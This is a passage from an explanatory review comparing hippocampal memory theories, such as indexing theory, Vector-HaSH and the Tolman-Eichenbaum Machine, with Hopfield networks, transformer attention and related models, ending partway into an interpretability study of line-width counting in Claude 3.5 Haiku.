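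### The hippocampus as an index

Teyler and DiScenna proposed in 1986 that the hippocampus works like the index of a book, and Teyler and Rudy updated the theory in 2007. Suppose you meet a friend at a harbour café. Your friend's face, the smell of coffee and the noise of the gulls each activate a different group of neurons in the neocortex. These groups send signals to a small set of hippocampal neurons, and the connections between the groups and that set grow stronger. When you smell coffee by the sea a week later, part of the cortical pattern returns and reactivates the hippocampal set. The set then reactivates the rest of the pattern, including the group that responded to your friend's face.

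*Temporal Flexibility of Systems Consolidation and the Synaptic Occupancy/Reset Theory (SORT)* explains why the brain might need an index. The neocortex has far more neurons than the hippocampus, but its connections are too sparse to link those neurons quickly. The hippocampus has dense connections and learns fast, but it is too small to hold much more than pointers. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* describes a strict version of the index theory, in which hippocampal neurons carry no information about what happened and only bind the cortical neurons that do.

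The most direct evidence comes from experiments that silence the hippocampal neurons that were active during learning. *Engram neurons* recounts that this suppresses both the reactivation of the matching cortical neurons and the recall of the memory. Recordings from birds that hide food provide another kind of evidence. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes a distinct pattern of hippocampal activity for each of more than 100 hidden items, which returned when the bird retrieved the item. Items hidden at the same spot had different patterns, which a map of places alone would not produce.

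The index probably carries some content. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* treats the birds' patterns as a likely index signal, but the same neurons also carry information about content. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, recorded from neurons in and around the hippocampus while patients learned to link a person with a place. Within a few trials, many cells that had first responded to one of the two pictures also responded to the other. An index needs to form links this quickly, but a cell that responds to a particular person already carries some content. Tanaka and McHugh (2018), in *The Hippocampal Engram as a Memory Index*, try to reconcile the index with the cognitive map. They report that CA1 cells that had switched on a gene marking recent activity indicate which environment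 the animal is in.

It is also unclear how long a memory needs its index. The original theory suggested that older memories might no longer rely on one. *Competitive Trace Theory* describes an experiment in which briefly silencing CA1 blocked recall of memories several weeks old, but longer silencing did not. Other regions may have taken over during the longer period, so intact recall after hippocampal damage doesn't prove that the healthy brain had stopped using the hippocampus for those memories.

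### From a Hopfield network to attention

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns in the connections between its neurons. Write each pattern as a row of numbers $x_n$, with +1 for an active neuron and −1 for an inactive one. Storing a pattern adds $x_n^T x_n$ to the matrix of connections $M$, which strengthens the connection between any two neurons in the same state. Presenting a cue $q$ then gives

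$$qM = q\sum_n x_n^T x_n = \sum_n (q\cdot x_n)\,x_n .$$

The result is a sum of the stored patterns, each weighted by how well it matches the cue. The network rounds every entry to +1 or −1 and repeats both steps until the entries stop changing.

The same arithmetic works for pairs. If each memory has a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$, storing it adds $k_n^T v_n$ to the matrix, and a query returns the values weighted by $q\cdot k_n$. Passing these scores through a softmax gives

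$$\hat v = \sum_n \text{softmax}(\beta\, q\cdot k)_n\, v_n ,$$

which is attention when $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose a memory holds three objects, a bell, a lamp and a rope, each with a key of eight signs. The query is the bell's key with its first sign flipped. Each key's score is the number of signs that match the query minus the number that don't.

| Value | Key | Score | Weight without softmax (score ÷ 8) | Softmax, $\beta = 1/\sqrt{8}$ | Softmax, $\beta = 1$ |
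|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | + + + + + + + + | 6 | 0.750 | 0.768 | 0.982 |
| Lamp | + + + + + + − − | 2 | 0.250 | 0.187 | 0.018 |
| Rope | + + − − − − + + | −2 | −0.250 | 0.045 | 0.000 |

Without the softmax, the network returns mostly the bell, but with a quarter of the lamp added and a quarter of the rope subtracted. This interference gets worse as the network stores more memories with overlapping keys. With $\beta = 1$, the softmax removes almost all of it. With the transformer's usual scaling, the bell's weight is hardly higher than without a softmax, so to retrieve the bell with little interference, a transformer has to learn longer queries and keys, which make the scores larger.

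Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, reached the same formula from Hopfield's side. They gave the network an energy that is low near stored patterns,

$$E(q) = \tfrac12\|q\|^2 - \tfrac1\beta \log\sum_n e^{\beta\, q\cdot x_n} + \text{constant},$$

and showed that replacing $q$ with the softmax-weighted sum of the patterns never raises it. If the patterns are different enough, a single step lands very close to the right one. The number of patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $d$, compared with about $0.14d$ for the classical network. The growth takes a while to show, however. In one case that Ramsauer and colleagues work out, with 20 dimensions and a 0.1% chance of failure, their formula guarantees only about seven patterns.

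When stored patterns resemble one another, the same retrieval step returns an average of them. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layers of trained transformers mostly average over all the patterns, and heads in later layers average over a subset. Many heads therefore return a blend of patterns instead of a single memory. A Hopfield network stores its memories in its connections, while a transformer computes new keys and values from each input text. The equivalence between the two covers one step of retrieval, not how memories form.

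### One neuron for each memory

Neurons can't easily carry out this retrieval step if the network contains only the neurons that represent the pattern. In such a network, a high capacity requires synapses that join three or more neurons at once. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, solve this by adding a second group of neurons. Feature neurons, with activity $v_i$, represent the pattern. Memory neurons, with activity $h_\mu$, each have synapses $\xi_{\mu i}$ that match one stored pattern:

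$$\tau_h \frac{dh_\mu}{dt} = \sum_i \xi_{\mu i}\, v_i - h_\mu, \qquad \tau_f \frac{dv_i}{dt} = \sum_\mu \xi_{\mu i}\,\text{softmax}(h)_\mu - v_i .$$

Each memory neuron sums its inputs to measure how well the current pattern matches the one it stores. The memory neurons then compete through the softmax, and those with the best matches push the feature neurons most strongly towards their stored patterns. If the memory neurons react much faster than the feature neurons, the circuit performs the attention step. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) also treats ordinary attention as this limiting case, and builds a new attention layer by dropping the assumption that the memory neurons are much faster.

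However, the circuit can't hold more memories than it has memory neurons. Krotov and Hopfield suggest that some of the main neurons in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, might be feature neurons and the rest memory neurons. They put the number of main CA3 neurons at about 300,000 in a rat and 2.3 million in a person. Even if each of those 2.3 million neurons held a memory, a person could form only about 80 new memories a day over an 80-year life. The death of one memory neuron would also erase one memory completely. The model also assumes that the synapses in both directions between two neurons are equally strong, which Krotov and Hopfield accept is unrealistic.

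### Separate codes for finding and for content

A Hopfield network uses the same pattern to find a memory and to represent its content. Gershman and colleagues argue that finding and representing a memory need different codes. Keys should be as distinct as possible, so that a query doesn't retrieve the wrong memory, while values should preserve what happened, including its similarity to other events. They propose that the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values. On this view, indexing theory describes a kind of key-value memory.

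Their evidence on keys includes a study of overlapping routes. As people learned the routes, hippocampal activity for the shared stretches became less similar from one route to the other, until it was less similar than activity for different places. This would not happen in a code meant to preserve content. People whose patterns separated more also told the routes apart better.

Other evidence comes from a study of forgetting in which people learned which location went with each word. After a delay they recalled fewer locations, but the ones they recalled were as precise as before, which is what one would expect if the keys fail and the values survive. People can also judge whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it, perhaps because they can match a query to a key before retrieving the value.

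In rats, the hippocampus seems necessary for finding the right memory. A day after a shock in one box, rats froze in that box but not in another. After a week they froze in both. After a brief return to the first box, rats could again tell the two apart, but rats with hippocampal damage could not.

The theory's breadth is a weakness, because if almost any trained network counts as a key-value memory, finding that the brain does too would be unsurprising. Gershman and colleagues explain that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, is equivalent to a key-value memory of its training examples, with past inputs as the keys and past errors as the values. They use this equivalence in a simulation of forgetting. A small network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9% after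 it learned to tell T-shirts from trousers. Amplifying the keys from the first task restored its performance without retraining.

The claim that keys and values lie in different brain regions is more informative, but researchers disagree about it. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, for example, uses the same hippocampal patterns as both keys and values. Gershman and colleagues call their links between brain and machine speculative. One of their predictions, that the separation of overlapping routes should be reversible, is still untested.

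### Grid states as a scaffold for memories

*Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus*, by Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), presents a model, Vector-HaSH, that uses grid cells to supply the keys. Grid cells come in modules, and the cells in each module share the same lattice spacing. In a small version of the model, three modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps in each of two directions, so they have 9, 16 and 25 states. Together, these 50 grid cells can form $9 \times 16 \times 25 = 3{,}600$ combinations of states. Each added module multiplies the number of combinations, so the supply of keys grows exponentially with the number of modules.

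The model stores and recalls a memory as follows.

1. Fixed random connections turn each combination of grid states into a pattern of hippocampal activity. Connections back to the grid cells make each combination stable, so the circuit corrects small errors.
2. To store an experience, the model picks an unused combination and strengthens the connections between its hippocampal pattern and the sensory neurons that are active.
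3. To recall it, a partial or noisy sensory cue activates a rough version of the hippocampal pattern. The grid cells pull this to the nearest stable state, which then reactivates the sensory pattern.

Only step 2 depends on the content of the experience. Ila Fiete, the senior author, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that the hippocampus can be thought of as "a pointer network".

Storing too many patterns in a Hopfield network wipes out all of them. Vector-HaSH recalls patterns perfectly until they outnumber its hippocampal cells, then gradually loses detail. With 400 hippocampal cells and 3,600 memories, about a ninth of the detail of each memory would survive. The model still recovers the grid state and hippocampal pattern exactly, so it finds the right memory but recalls it in poor detail. This gradual loss looks more like human forgetting than a sudden collapse does.

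The scaffold also helps with sequences. An ordinary sequence memory has to reconstruct each full pattern from the previous one. Vector-HaSH needs only a two-dimensional step across the grid, the same kind of signal path integration uses. With 500 hippocampal cells, it replayed a sequence of 14,000 grid states, while a Hopfield-type network failed within about 50 steps. Chandra and colleagues use the same idea to explain memory palaces, in which people memorise a deck of cards by imagining each card at a spot along a familiar route. The remembered spots become a second scaffold for the cards.

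Much of the support for the model consists of simulations that reproduce known findings, and the model is built from grid cells with the properties it needs. But Chandra and colleagues also make predictions that would count against the model if they failed. Damage to grid cells should impair memory for events, even events that have nothing to do with space. And grid activity should be the same when someone imagines walking through a childhood home as when they use that home as a memory palace.

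### Induction heads and the recall of lists

When people study a list of words and then recall them in any order, they tend to follow each word with one they studied close to it, more often one that came just after it than just before. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias in induction heads, which look up what followed an earlier appearance of the current word.

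They compared the heads with the context maintenance and retrieval model, an influential account of human recall. In that model, each word becomes linked to a context $t_i$ that drifts as the list goes on:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{in}},$$

where $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is the contribution of the current word and $\rho$ keeps the length of $t_i$ at one. With unrelated words and $\beta = 0.7$, $\rho$ is about 0.71, so the contexts of neighbouring words have a similarity of 0.71, falling to 0.51 two words apart and 0.36 three apart. Recalling a word brings back its context, which then brings back words from nearby in the list. With $\beta = 1$ nothing carries over, and the model recites the list in exact order. A value of 0.7 gives something closer to human recall, which sometimes skips words.

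One type of induction circuit works in much the same two steps. A first head finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position. A second head uses that position to find the token that came next. The position encoding has the same function here as the drifting context.

Ji-An and colleagues gave GPT-2 a random list of tokens twice. During the repeat, the attention head with the clearest induction pattern gave higher scores to tokens within two places of the current token's earlier copy than to those four or more places away. It also scored tokens after that copy higher than tokens before it. Such heads often appear in the middle and late layers of larger models, and removing them affected the models' ability to learn from their prompts.

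The forward bias is not very surprising, because researchers identify induction heads by their attention to the next token. The bias towards other nearby tokens is more interesting, but the curve shows scores before the softmax, which reduces the influence of the lower ones. A second type of induction circuit, which relies on heads that copy the previous token, matches the human model less closely, and this second type helped to produce the word lattices in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison therefore supports the idea that transformers and people use order in a similar way to find the next item, but not that they share a general memory mechanism.

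### What the context window lacks

At every layer, a language model stores a key and a value for each token in its context window, the text it can attend to at once. It keeps them exactly, whether or not they matter, until the session ends. They are then discarded, and the model's weights are unchanged. The hippocampus uses a small share of its cells for each event. It loses detail and confuses similar events, but a memory can last for years.

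Sleep adds to the difference between the hippocampal index and attention. According to indexing theory, reactivating an index during sleep also reactivates the cortical neurons it points to, which strengthens the connections between them until the neocortex may eventually be able to retrieve the memory without the index. Attention does not move information from the context window into the weights. Training changes the weights, but it uses a fixed collection of texts rather than what the model has just processed.

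Forgetting might be one way in which human memory and transformer attention are more alike than they seem. If Gershman and colleagues are right that most human forgetting is a failure to retrieve a memory that still exists, it resembles a language model failing to use a sentence in its prompt. However, we know the sentence is still in the prompt, whereas we can only infer that forgotten memories survive from the cases in which they come back.

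The Transmitter's *Thinking about thinking* looks to the neocortex instead of the hippocampus. It compares the way transformers keep earlier words available with waves of activity that travel across the neocortex and briefly change its synapses. This proposal starts from the same feature of the transformer as the hippocampal one and is just as speculative.

### The giant hippocampus

*The Giant Hippocampus* by Seol (2026), an independent researcher, takes the comparison furthest, arguing that AI developers have built a giant hippocampus and given it the work of the whole brain. Seol considers the transformer similar in function to the hippocampal formation because both bind items to their context and retrieve them from partial cues. Regions of the neocortex differ in structure, which Seol attributes to their different tasks, whereas engineers use the transformer for text, images and sound,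 largely because it suits the available chips. Seol recommends keeping the transformer as a memory module, alongside separate modules for vision, hearing, working memory and the selection of actions.

Seol says the likeness is in function, not anatomy. Seol also rightly points out that a longer context window gives a model more to consult, but working memory also has to select a few things and protect them from distraction.

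The comparison with the hippocampus is less secure. It relies partly on the result of Ramsauer and colleagues, which links attention to associative memory in general. Krotov and Hopfield apply the same mathematics to recognising colours, without tying those memories to the hippocampus. Attention is also only part of a transformer. The neurons that add months in Llama-3.1-8B and those that detect lines of discs in Othello-GPT lie outside the attention heads. Neither computation looks much like recalling an episode, so the comparison suits some attention heads better than the whole network.

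Seol's argument for building structure into models would hold even if transformers were nothing like the hippocampus. Seol points out that convolutional networks, which have the local structure of images built in, learned to recognise images from much less data than later architectures needed. Training a modular system and a transformer on the same data would test Seol's design advice.

### Key-value memory on the four tests

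A key-value memory can serve as a map only if its keys encode how the stored items are related. The keys for the bell, the lamp and the rope don't, but the memory can still retrieve the objects. In Vector-HaSH, the keys of places in a room preserve their spatial relations because the animal's movements update the grid. For memories without a spatial dimension, the grid states can be arbitrary, so the distance between two of them on the grid need not reflect how the memories are related.

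Silencing the hippocampal neurons impairs recall, and removing induction heads impairs learning from a prompt. These experiments are good evidence that both systems use a memory, but they don't show that either uses a layout.

Completing a pattern from a part of it isn't inference either, because the whole pattern was already stored. Vector-HaSH can infer something new only when it can use movement. After a short walk through a new room, it predicts the landmarks along a route it has never taken, because different routes to the same spot lead to the same grid state. It also reuses one set of grid states for every room and every list. A standard transformer's position encoding is reusable too, but it is based on token count, so two routes of different lengths to the same place would end with different position encodings.

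## A hippocampus model rewritten as a transformer

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), a model of the hippocampus, has a location code that depends on how an agent has moved, whereas a standard position encoding counts tokens. In 2021 Whittington and colleagues showed that, after some simplifications, TEM retrieves memories by almost the same formula as attention, with the location code serving as the position encoding. They then built the matching transformer, TEM-t. This is the most exact link between transformers and the hippocampus, but it connects a transformer only to a model of the hippocampus.

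### Predicting the next object in a new world

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) trained a model called TEM on many small worlds. In the square worlds, an agent wanders over a grid of 64 to 121 locations, each containing an object. TEM receives the current object and the agent's next move, and has to predict the next object. It gets no coordinates or picture of the grid. Each new world has different objects in different places, but one step each north, east, south and west still brings the agent back to where it started.

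A model that has learned the rules of the grid can predict every link between locations after visiting each location once, while a model that only memorises moves has to experience every link first. In one small example from the 2020 paper, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links.

Neighbouring places usually look alike in the real world, which would make prediction easier, so the researchers placed the objects at random. That way, only the rules of movement could shape what the model learned. Random placement also rules out the explanation that worked for the circle of months. Averaged over many worlds, all pairs of objects are neighbours equally often, so counts of which objects occur together contain no information about the layout.

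The same task also covers non-spatial relations, such as rankings of four to six items and family trees of 15 or 31 people. After training on other families, TEM could learn that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, then infer that Fran is Bob's niece.

### How TEM works

TEM represents the agent's location as a row of numbers, $g_t$. Each kind of move $a$ has its own learned matrix $W_a$, which updates the code:

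$$g_{t+1} = \sigma(g_t W_a),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. This is path integration, extended to any kind of relation. The matrices have to give each location its own code, and they have to produce that code whichever route the agent takes. In a family tree, the matrix for "uncle" must have the same effect as "father" followed by "brother", but a different effect from "brother" followed by "father".

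TEM then binds the location to the observation $x_t$ by multiplying every element of one by every element of the other. This outer product is a table, which TEM writes out as one long row:

$$p_t = \text{flatten}(x_t^T g_t).$$

An element of $p_t$ is active only if both its sensory element and its location element are active. In the proposed anatomy, $g$ corresponds to the medial entorhinal cortex, $x$ to the lateral entorhinal cortex and $p$ to the hippocampus.

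Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between cells that are active together, stores these patterns in a matrix:

$$M_t = \sum_{\tau < t} p_\tau^T p_\tau .$$

Only $M$ stores where the cat is in a particular world. $M$ changes at every step, whereas training adjusts the matrices $W_a$ slowly over many worlds and then leaves them fixed.

Errors build up in $g$, as in any path integration. To limit these errors, TEM retrieves the locations where the current object appeared before and moves $g$ towards them.

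### From Hebbian memory to attention

Suppose the agent has just moved, and TEM has to predict the object at its new location. TEM builds a query by pairing the location code equally with every sensory element, $q_t = \text{flatten}(\mathbf{1}^T g_t)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of ones. Multiplying the query by the memory gives the same kind of sum as in a Hopfield network:

$$q_t M_t = \sum_\tau (q_t \cdot p_\tau)\, p_\tau .$$

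This line simplifies the full model, which applies a nonlinear function after the multiplication and repeats both operations until the pattern settles. Whittington and colleagues considered a single step with no nonlinearity.

The next line expands the dot product, with $i$ counting sensory elements and $j$ counting location elements:

$$q_t \cdot p_\tau = \sum_{i,j} g_{t,j}\, x_{\tau,i}\, g_{\tau,j} = \bar x_\tau\,(g_t \cdot g_\tau), \qquad \bar x_\tau = \sum_i x_{\tau,i}.$$

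The past observation now affects the match only through the sum of its elements. The rest of the match compares the current location with a past one.

To extract the object from the retrieved pattern, TEM adds up the pattern over its location elements. This turns each $p_\tau$ into $\bar g_\tau x_\tau$, where $\bar g_\tau$ is the sum of the elements of $g_\tau$, so the prediction is

$$\hat x_t = \sum_\tau \bar g_\tau\, \bar x_\tau\, (g_t \cdot g_\tau)\, x_\tau .$$

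The third simplification treats $\bar g_\tau \bar x_\tau$ as a constant, $\alpha$. If past location codes form the rows of a matrix $G$ and past observations the rows of $X$, the prediction is the expression on the left, and the attention formula is on the right:

$$\hat x_t = \alpha\, g_t G^T X \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \hat x_t = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t G^T}{\sqrt d}\right) X .$$

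If the weightings weren't constant, TEM would retrieve some memories more readily than others wherever the agent was. Whittington and colleagues think training probably prevents this, but they don't report measurements of the weightings. The fourth change, the softmax, doesn't follow from TEM, and they added it because transformers have it.

The algebra therefore shows that one simplified step of TEM's retrieval is attention without the softmax. Quanta Magazine's *How Transformers Seem to Mimic Parts of the Brain* goes too far in calling the hippocampus a transformer "in disguise".

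### Changes to the transformer

An ordinary attention layer computes queries, keys and values from activations that mix content with position. TEM-t separates the two:

- Queries and keys come from the location code alone, through the same matrix.
- Values come from the observations alone.
- The location codes come from learned, action-dependent updates, $e_{t+1} = \sigma(e_t W_a)$, instead of a fixed pattern of sines and cosines.

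The symbol $e$ in the transformer means the same as $g$ in TEM. Like a language model, TEM-t attends only to earlier steps. It stores a new memory only if it doesn't already have one for the same object at the same location, because frequently visited places would otherwise dominate the average. Drift correction becomes a second attention operation that works in the opposite direction, comparing objects and returning location codes.

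### The four-step loop

A made-up four-number code is enough to work through the loop. The first two numbers represent east-west position and the last two represent north-south position. A step north turns the second pair by 90 degrees, and a step south turns it back. Steps east and west do the same to the first pair. The agent starts at the cat with the code (1, 0, 1, 0), then goes north to the dog, east to the frog and south to the pig. A final step west returns the code to (1, 0, 1, 0). The table compares this query with the four stored locations.

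| Object | Stored location code | Match with query | Share without softmax | Softmax, $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.907 |
| Dog | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Frog | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| Pig | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.045 |

Both versions rank the cat highest, although the agent has never gone west from the pig. The constant weighting doesn't make the prediction worse in this example. If each object is coded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, $\bar x_\tau$ is always 1, and every location code adds up to 2.

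The softmax helps only if it is sharp enough. With the transformer's usual scaling, $\beta = 1/\sqrt{4}$, the cat's weight would be just 0.39. TEM-t raises $\beta$ with the logarithm of the number of memories, so that adding memories doesn't dilute the weight on the best match.

The example also shows why the transformer version uses cells more efficiently. With four sensory elements and four location elements, TEM needs 16 cells, one for each combination. TEM-t needs eight cells for the elements and one more for each memory. Adding a third kind of information with ten elements would increase TEM's 16 cells to 160 but add only ten cells to TEM-t.

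This code repeats every four steps, so in a larger world it would be the same for places four steps apart. Adding pairs that turn by smaller angles would fix that, much as grid cells come in modules with different spacings.

### Grid-like codes and place-like memories

TEM and TEM-t each learned their own location code by predicting objects, rather than being given one like the code in the example. In both, some elements of the code fired in lattices resembling those of grid cells. Others fired in parallel stripes, like the band cells that researchers have reported in rodents. In TEM, grid-like cells that fired next to each other in one world did so in the others too. TEM also developed two other kinds of cells found in rodents, depending on how the agent moved. When the agent tended to stay near the walls, TEM developed cells that fired along the borders, and when the agent tended to approach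 objects, TEM developed cells that fired at a certain distance and direction from any object.

The place-like cells in TEM-t come from Krotov and Hopfield's circuit, in which each memory neuron computes the softmax weight of one stored memory. In the loop example, the cat's neuron has an activity of 0.907 at the cat's location, 0.045 one step away and 0.002 at the opposite corner, so its firing field is around the cat. In a new world the same neuron stores a different memory, and its field moves to an unrelated location. Whittington and colleagues found both the fields and the random remapping in their simulations. This is less surprising than the lattices, because a sharp softmax over memories of single locations will almost inevitably produce neurons that fire at single locations.

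Real place cells don't remap entirely at random, and the 2020 paper provides some of the evidence. A grid cell fires at many locations, so a place cell's firing location can move a long way between two rooms and still match one of the same grid cell's. The researchers tested this in recordings from seven rats that foraged in two boxes. For each pair of a grid cell and a place cell, they measured how strongly the grid cell fired where the place cell fired most. The values in the two boxes correlated at 0.32 over 115 pairs. In four mice that foraged in a real and a virtual box, the correlation was 0.27 over 64 pairs. These correlations are modest, but so was the 0.31 from TEM's cells, because a place cell can receive input from grids of several spacings.

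TEM predicts this link because its hippocampal cells combine location codes with observations. The memory neurons in TEM-t don't show the link. Whittington and colleagues accept that these neurons can't fully explain the hippocampus, and suggest that it may also contain cells whose firing comes directly from the location code. TEM-t therefore needs an extra assumption to explain the observed link.

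It is also unclear which part of a transformer should correspond to place cells. Kim, Kwon and colleagues changed the function that a transformer's neurons apply to their input so that it imitates a receptor the hippocampus needs for memory (*Transformer as a hippocampal memory consolidation model based on NMDAR-inspired nonlinearity*). The change affected long-term memory in a navigation task. A related paper, *Transformer needs NMDA receptor nonlinearity for long-term memory*, suggests that place cells may correspond to neurons in the small networks between attention layers rather than to part of attention itself.

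TEM-t learned the task from far fewer examples than TEM and needed less computing time for each training step. However, Whittington and colleagues used the original TEM code without optimising it for speed, and write that they "cannot claim this to be a fair comparison". They also stopped training after 20,000 steps, although TEM can need up to 50,000.

### What the correspondence leaves open

Whittington and colleagues' claim is about the mathematics connecting TEM-t to existing models of the hippocampus. They say they don't infer a close relationship between transformers and the brain from the fact that both have grid-like cells. The claim's relevance to the brain therefore depends on how good those models are. The 2020 paper describes TEM as a computational-level explanation that ignores many known properties of hippocampal anatomy and is not biophysically realistic. TEM's successful prediction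 about remapping is a reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't show that the hippocampus retrieves memories with a softmax.

Ordinary language models also lack position encodings that respond to actions, which are what make TEM-t a model of navigation. A network can sometimes make up for this in its layers, as TaxiGPT does, but it has to learn to do so from the data. Whittington and colleagues suggest that grammar might play the role in language that the grid plays in space, with the model inferring position encodings as it processes text, but they did not build such a language model.

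Hippocampal amnesia is also a problem for any claim that language models work like the hippocampus, because people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand speech. If the brain uses something like a transformer for language, most of it must be outside the hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues propose that short-term memory neurons in the neocortex could serve this function, since following a sentence doesn't require lasting memories or links between many brain regions. But Behrens, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't expect transformers to be how we end up thinking about language in the brain.

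The argument from amnesia is strong for sentence processing but weaker for the use of a long context. Patients with amnesia do have trouble remembering events, so the hippocampus could still be the better comparison when a language model retrieves a detail from much earlier in its prompt. TEM-t provides no evidence either way, because it processes objects on a grid, not text.

### MapFormer and the cost of updating step by step

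TEM-t has to multiply its location code by one action matrix after another, so it loses much of the speed that transformers normally gain by processing all the tokens of a training sequence at once. It also has to receive actions and observations separately. *MapFormer* removes both limitations for grids.

The solution is to store position as angles, as in the loop example. Each token produces a number $\Delta_t$ for every pair of elements in the code, and the pair's total angle is

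$$\theta_t = \omega \sum_{s \le t} \Delta_s ,$$

where $\omega$ is a learned speed that sets the pair's scale. A computer can calculate all these running totals in parallel. If every token added the same fixed amount, the result would be the rotary position encoding (RoPE) that many current language models use. MapFormer instead learns how much each token should add. After training, observations added almost nothing, and opposite moves cancelled each other. Accuracy became perfect as soon as the network had learned to separate moves from observations.

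In the main test, the models read a 128-step walk on a grid 64 locations wide and predicted the object whenever the walk returned to an earlier location. The table gives their accuracy on these walks and on 256-step walks on a grid twice as wide, which they had not trained on. CoPE and TAPE are earlier position encodings that also depend on the input.

| Model | Layers | Same length | Longer walks |
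|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 4 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| TAPE | 4 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| CoPE | 4 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| MapFormer, position mixed with content | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| MapFormer, position only | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

CoPE can skip tokens but can only count upwards, so it cannot represent a step back. This is why even a four-layer version fails on a line of locations.

An ordinary transformer with 12 layers, the foraging model of Baumgartner and colleagues, did learn to navigate, though on much smaller grids. The MapFormer comparison only covers models with up to four layers, so it mainly shows how much training and depth a suitable position encoding can save.

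The faster model lacks some of the generality of TEM, which handled family trees as well as grids. The faster model's angles add up to the same sum in any order, which is right for steps on a grid but wrong for family relations such as "father" and "brother", where order matters. *MapFormer* notes that such relations need more complicated matrices, which may be slower to compute.

### Hippoformer and built-in grids

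TEM's outer products are slow, and TEM-t keeps a list of memories that grows with every new place. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to address both problems in *Hippoformer*. Their model, mm-TEM, stores the links between locations and observations in a small network whose weights keep changing while the model runs. Hippoformer combines this long-term memory with an ordinary transformer that attends only to the recent past.

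The path-integrating part of mm-TEM also developed grid-like codes. Li and colleagues found that the spacing of these grids depended on how often the memory updated, which they connect to how far ahead the model predicts. According to a machine-written summary of *Hippoformer*, networks with more regular grids tended to predict better ($r = 0.65$), but some did well without them.

According to the summary, mm-TEM reached nearly 90% accuracy on two-dimensional grids within 5,000 training steps, while TEM reached about 60% after 20,000. In three-dimensional scenes, Hippoformer was only slightly better than a plain transformer at predicting the next frame (errors of 1.27 and 1.29, in thousandths). Its spatial memory helped more when the models had to imagine many frames ahead and could no longer rely on recent ones. Its error was then 9.7, compared with 36.1 for the transformer.

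A newer model has the grid built in. *Hierarchical Spatiotemporal World Modeling with Content-Adaptive Spatial Addressing* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSTFormer, which predicts what a camera will see as it moves through a building. Its early layers attend to recent frames by time, and its later layers attend to older frames by place. The place code is a set of waves in groups of three directions, 120 degrees apart, a combination that produces a triangular lattice. A movement $\Delta\mathbf{r}$ advances the phase of each wave $\mathbf{k}$ by $\mathbf{k}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{r}$. The model estimates how far it has moved but is given its true heading.

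HiSTFormer was trained on sequences of 320 frames. In one test, it received 500 frames and then predicted the next 500 from the camera's movements and headings alone.

| Model | Error, virtual mazes | Error, indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.0281 | 0.0141 |
| HPC-MEC, another model inspired by the hippocampus | 0.0159 | 0.0115 |
| HiSTFormer | 0.0133 | 0.0078 |

The other models also received the true headings, so that information doesn't explain the advantage. The result is good evidence that a code like that of grid cells helps with this kind of prediction. It can't be evidence that transformers and brains arrive at such a code independently, because the engineers copied it from the brain.

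### A model designed to pass the four tests

TEM and TEM-t do better on the four tests than any of the networks trained on text, games or taxi routes. Their location codes have a clear layout, and a location has the same code whichever route the agent takes to it. Both models also use that layout. For TEM-t, no editing experiment is needed to show this, because its main retrieval step compares only location codes. Both models pass the inference test by predicting the object at the end of a link they have never taken. They also reuse one set of action matrices in every new world, just as the grid lattice carries over to a new room. However, the new worlds in these experiments had the same kind of structure as the training worlds.

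The researchers designed the models to achieve most of this success. They separated location from content because neuroscientists believe that the entorhinal cortex does so, and they gave the models a mechanism for path integration. The lattices are more informative because the researchers didn't specify them. How informative depends on whether such lattices appear in trained networks generally or only under particular design choices. TaxiGPT offers a different kind of evidence because it learned to update its position without a built-in mechanism for path integration.

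## Place-like and grid-like units in artificial networks

The question of how much TEM-t's lattices reveal about the brain also applies to other artificial units that resemble its spatial cells. Researchers have reported such units in networks that predict text, track a moving animal or recognise objects. The best-understood case is in a commercial language model.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

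Many documents have lines of limited width, so a language model predicts their text better if it can detect when a line is full. It receives the text as tokens, without an image of the line or a count of each token's characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, detects this.

In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, which doesn't. The model therefore has to count the characters so far, estimate the maximum line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

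Gurnee and colleagues used a method similar to a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, and found ten that respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate the count.

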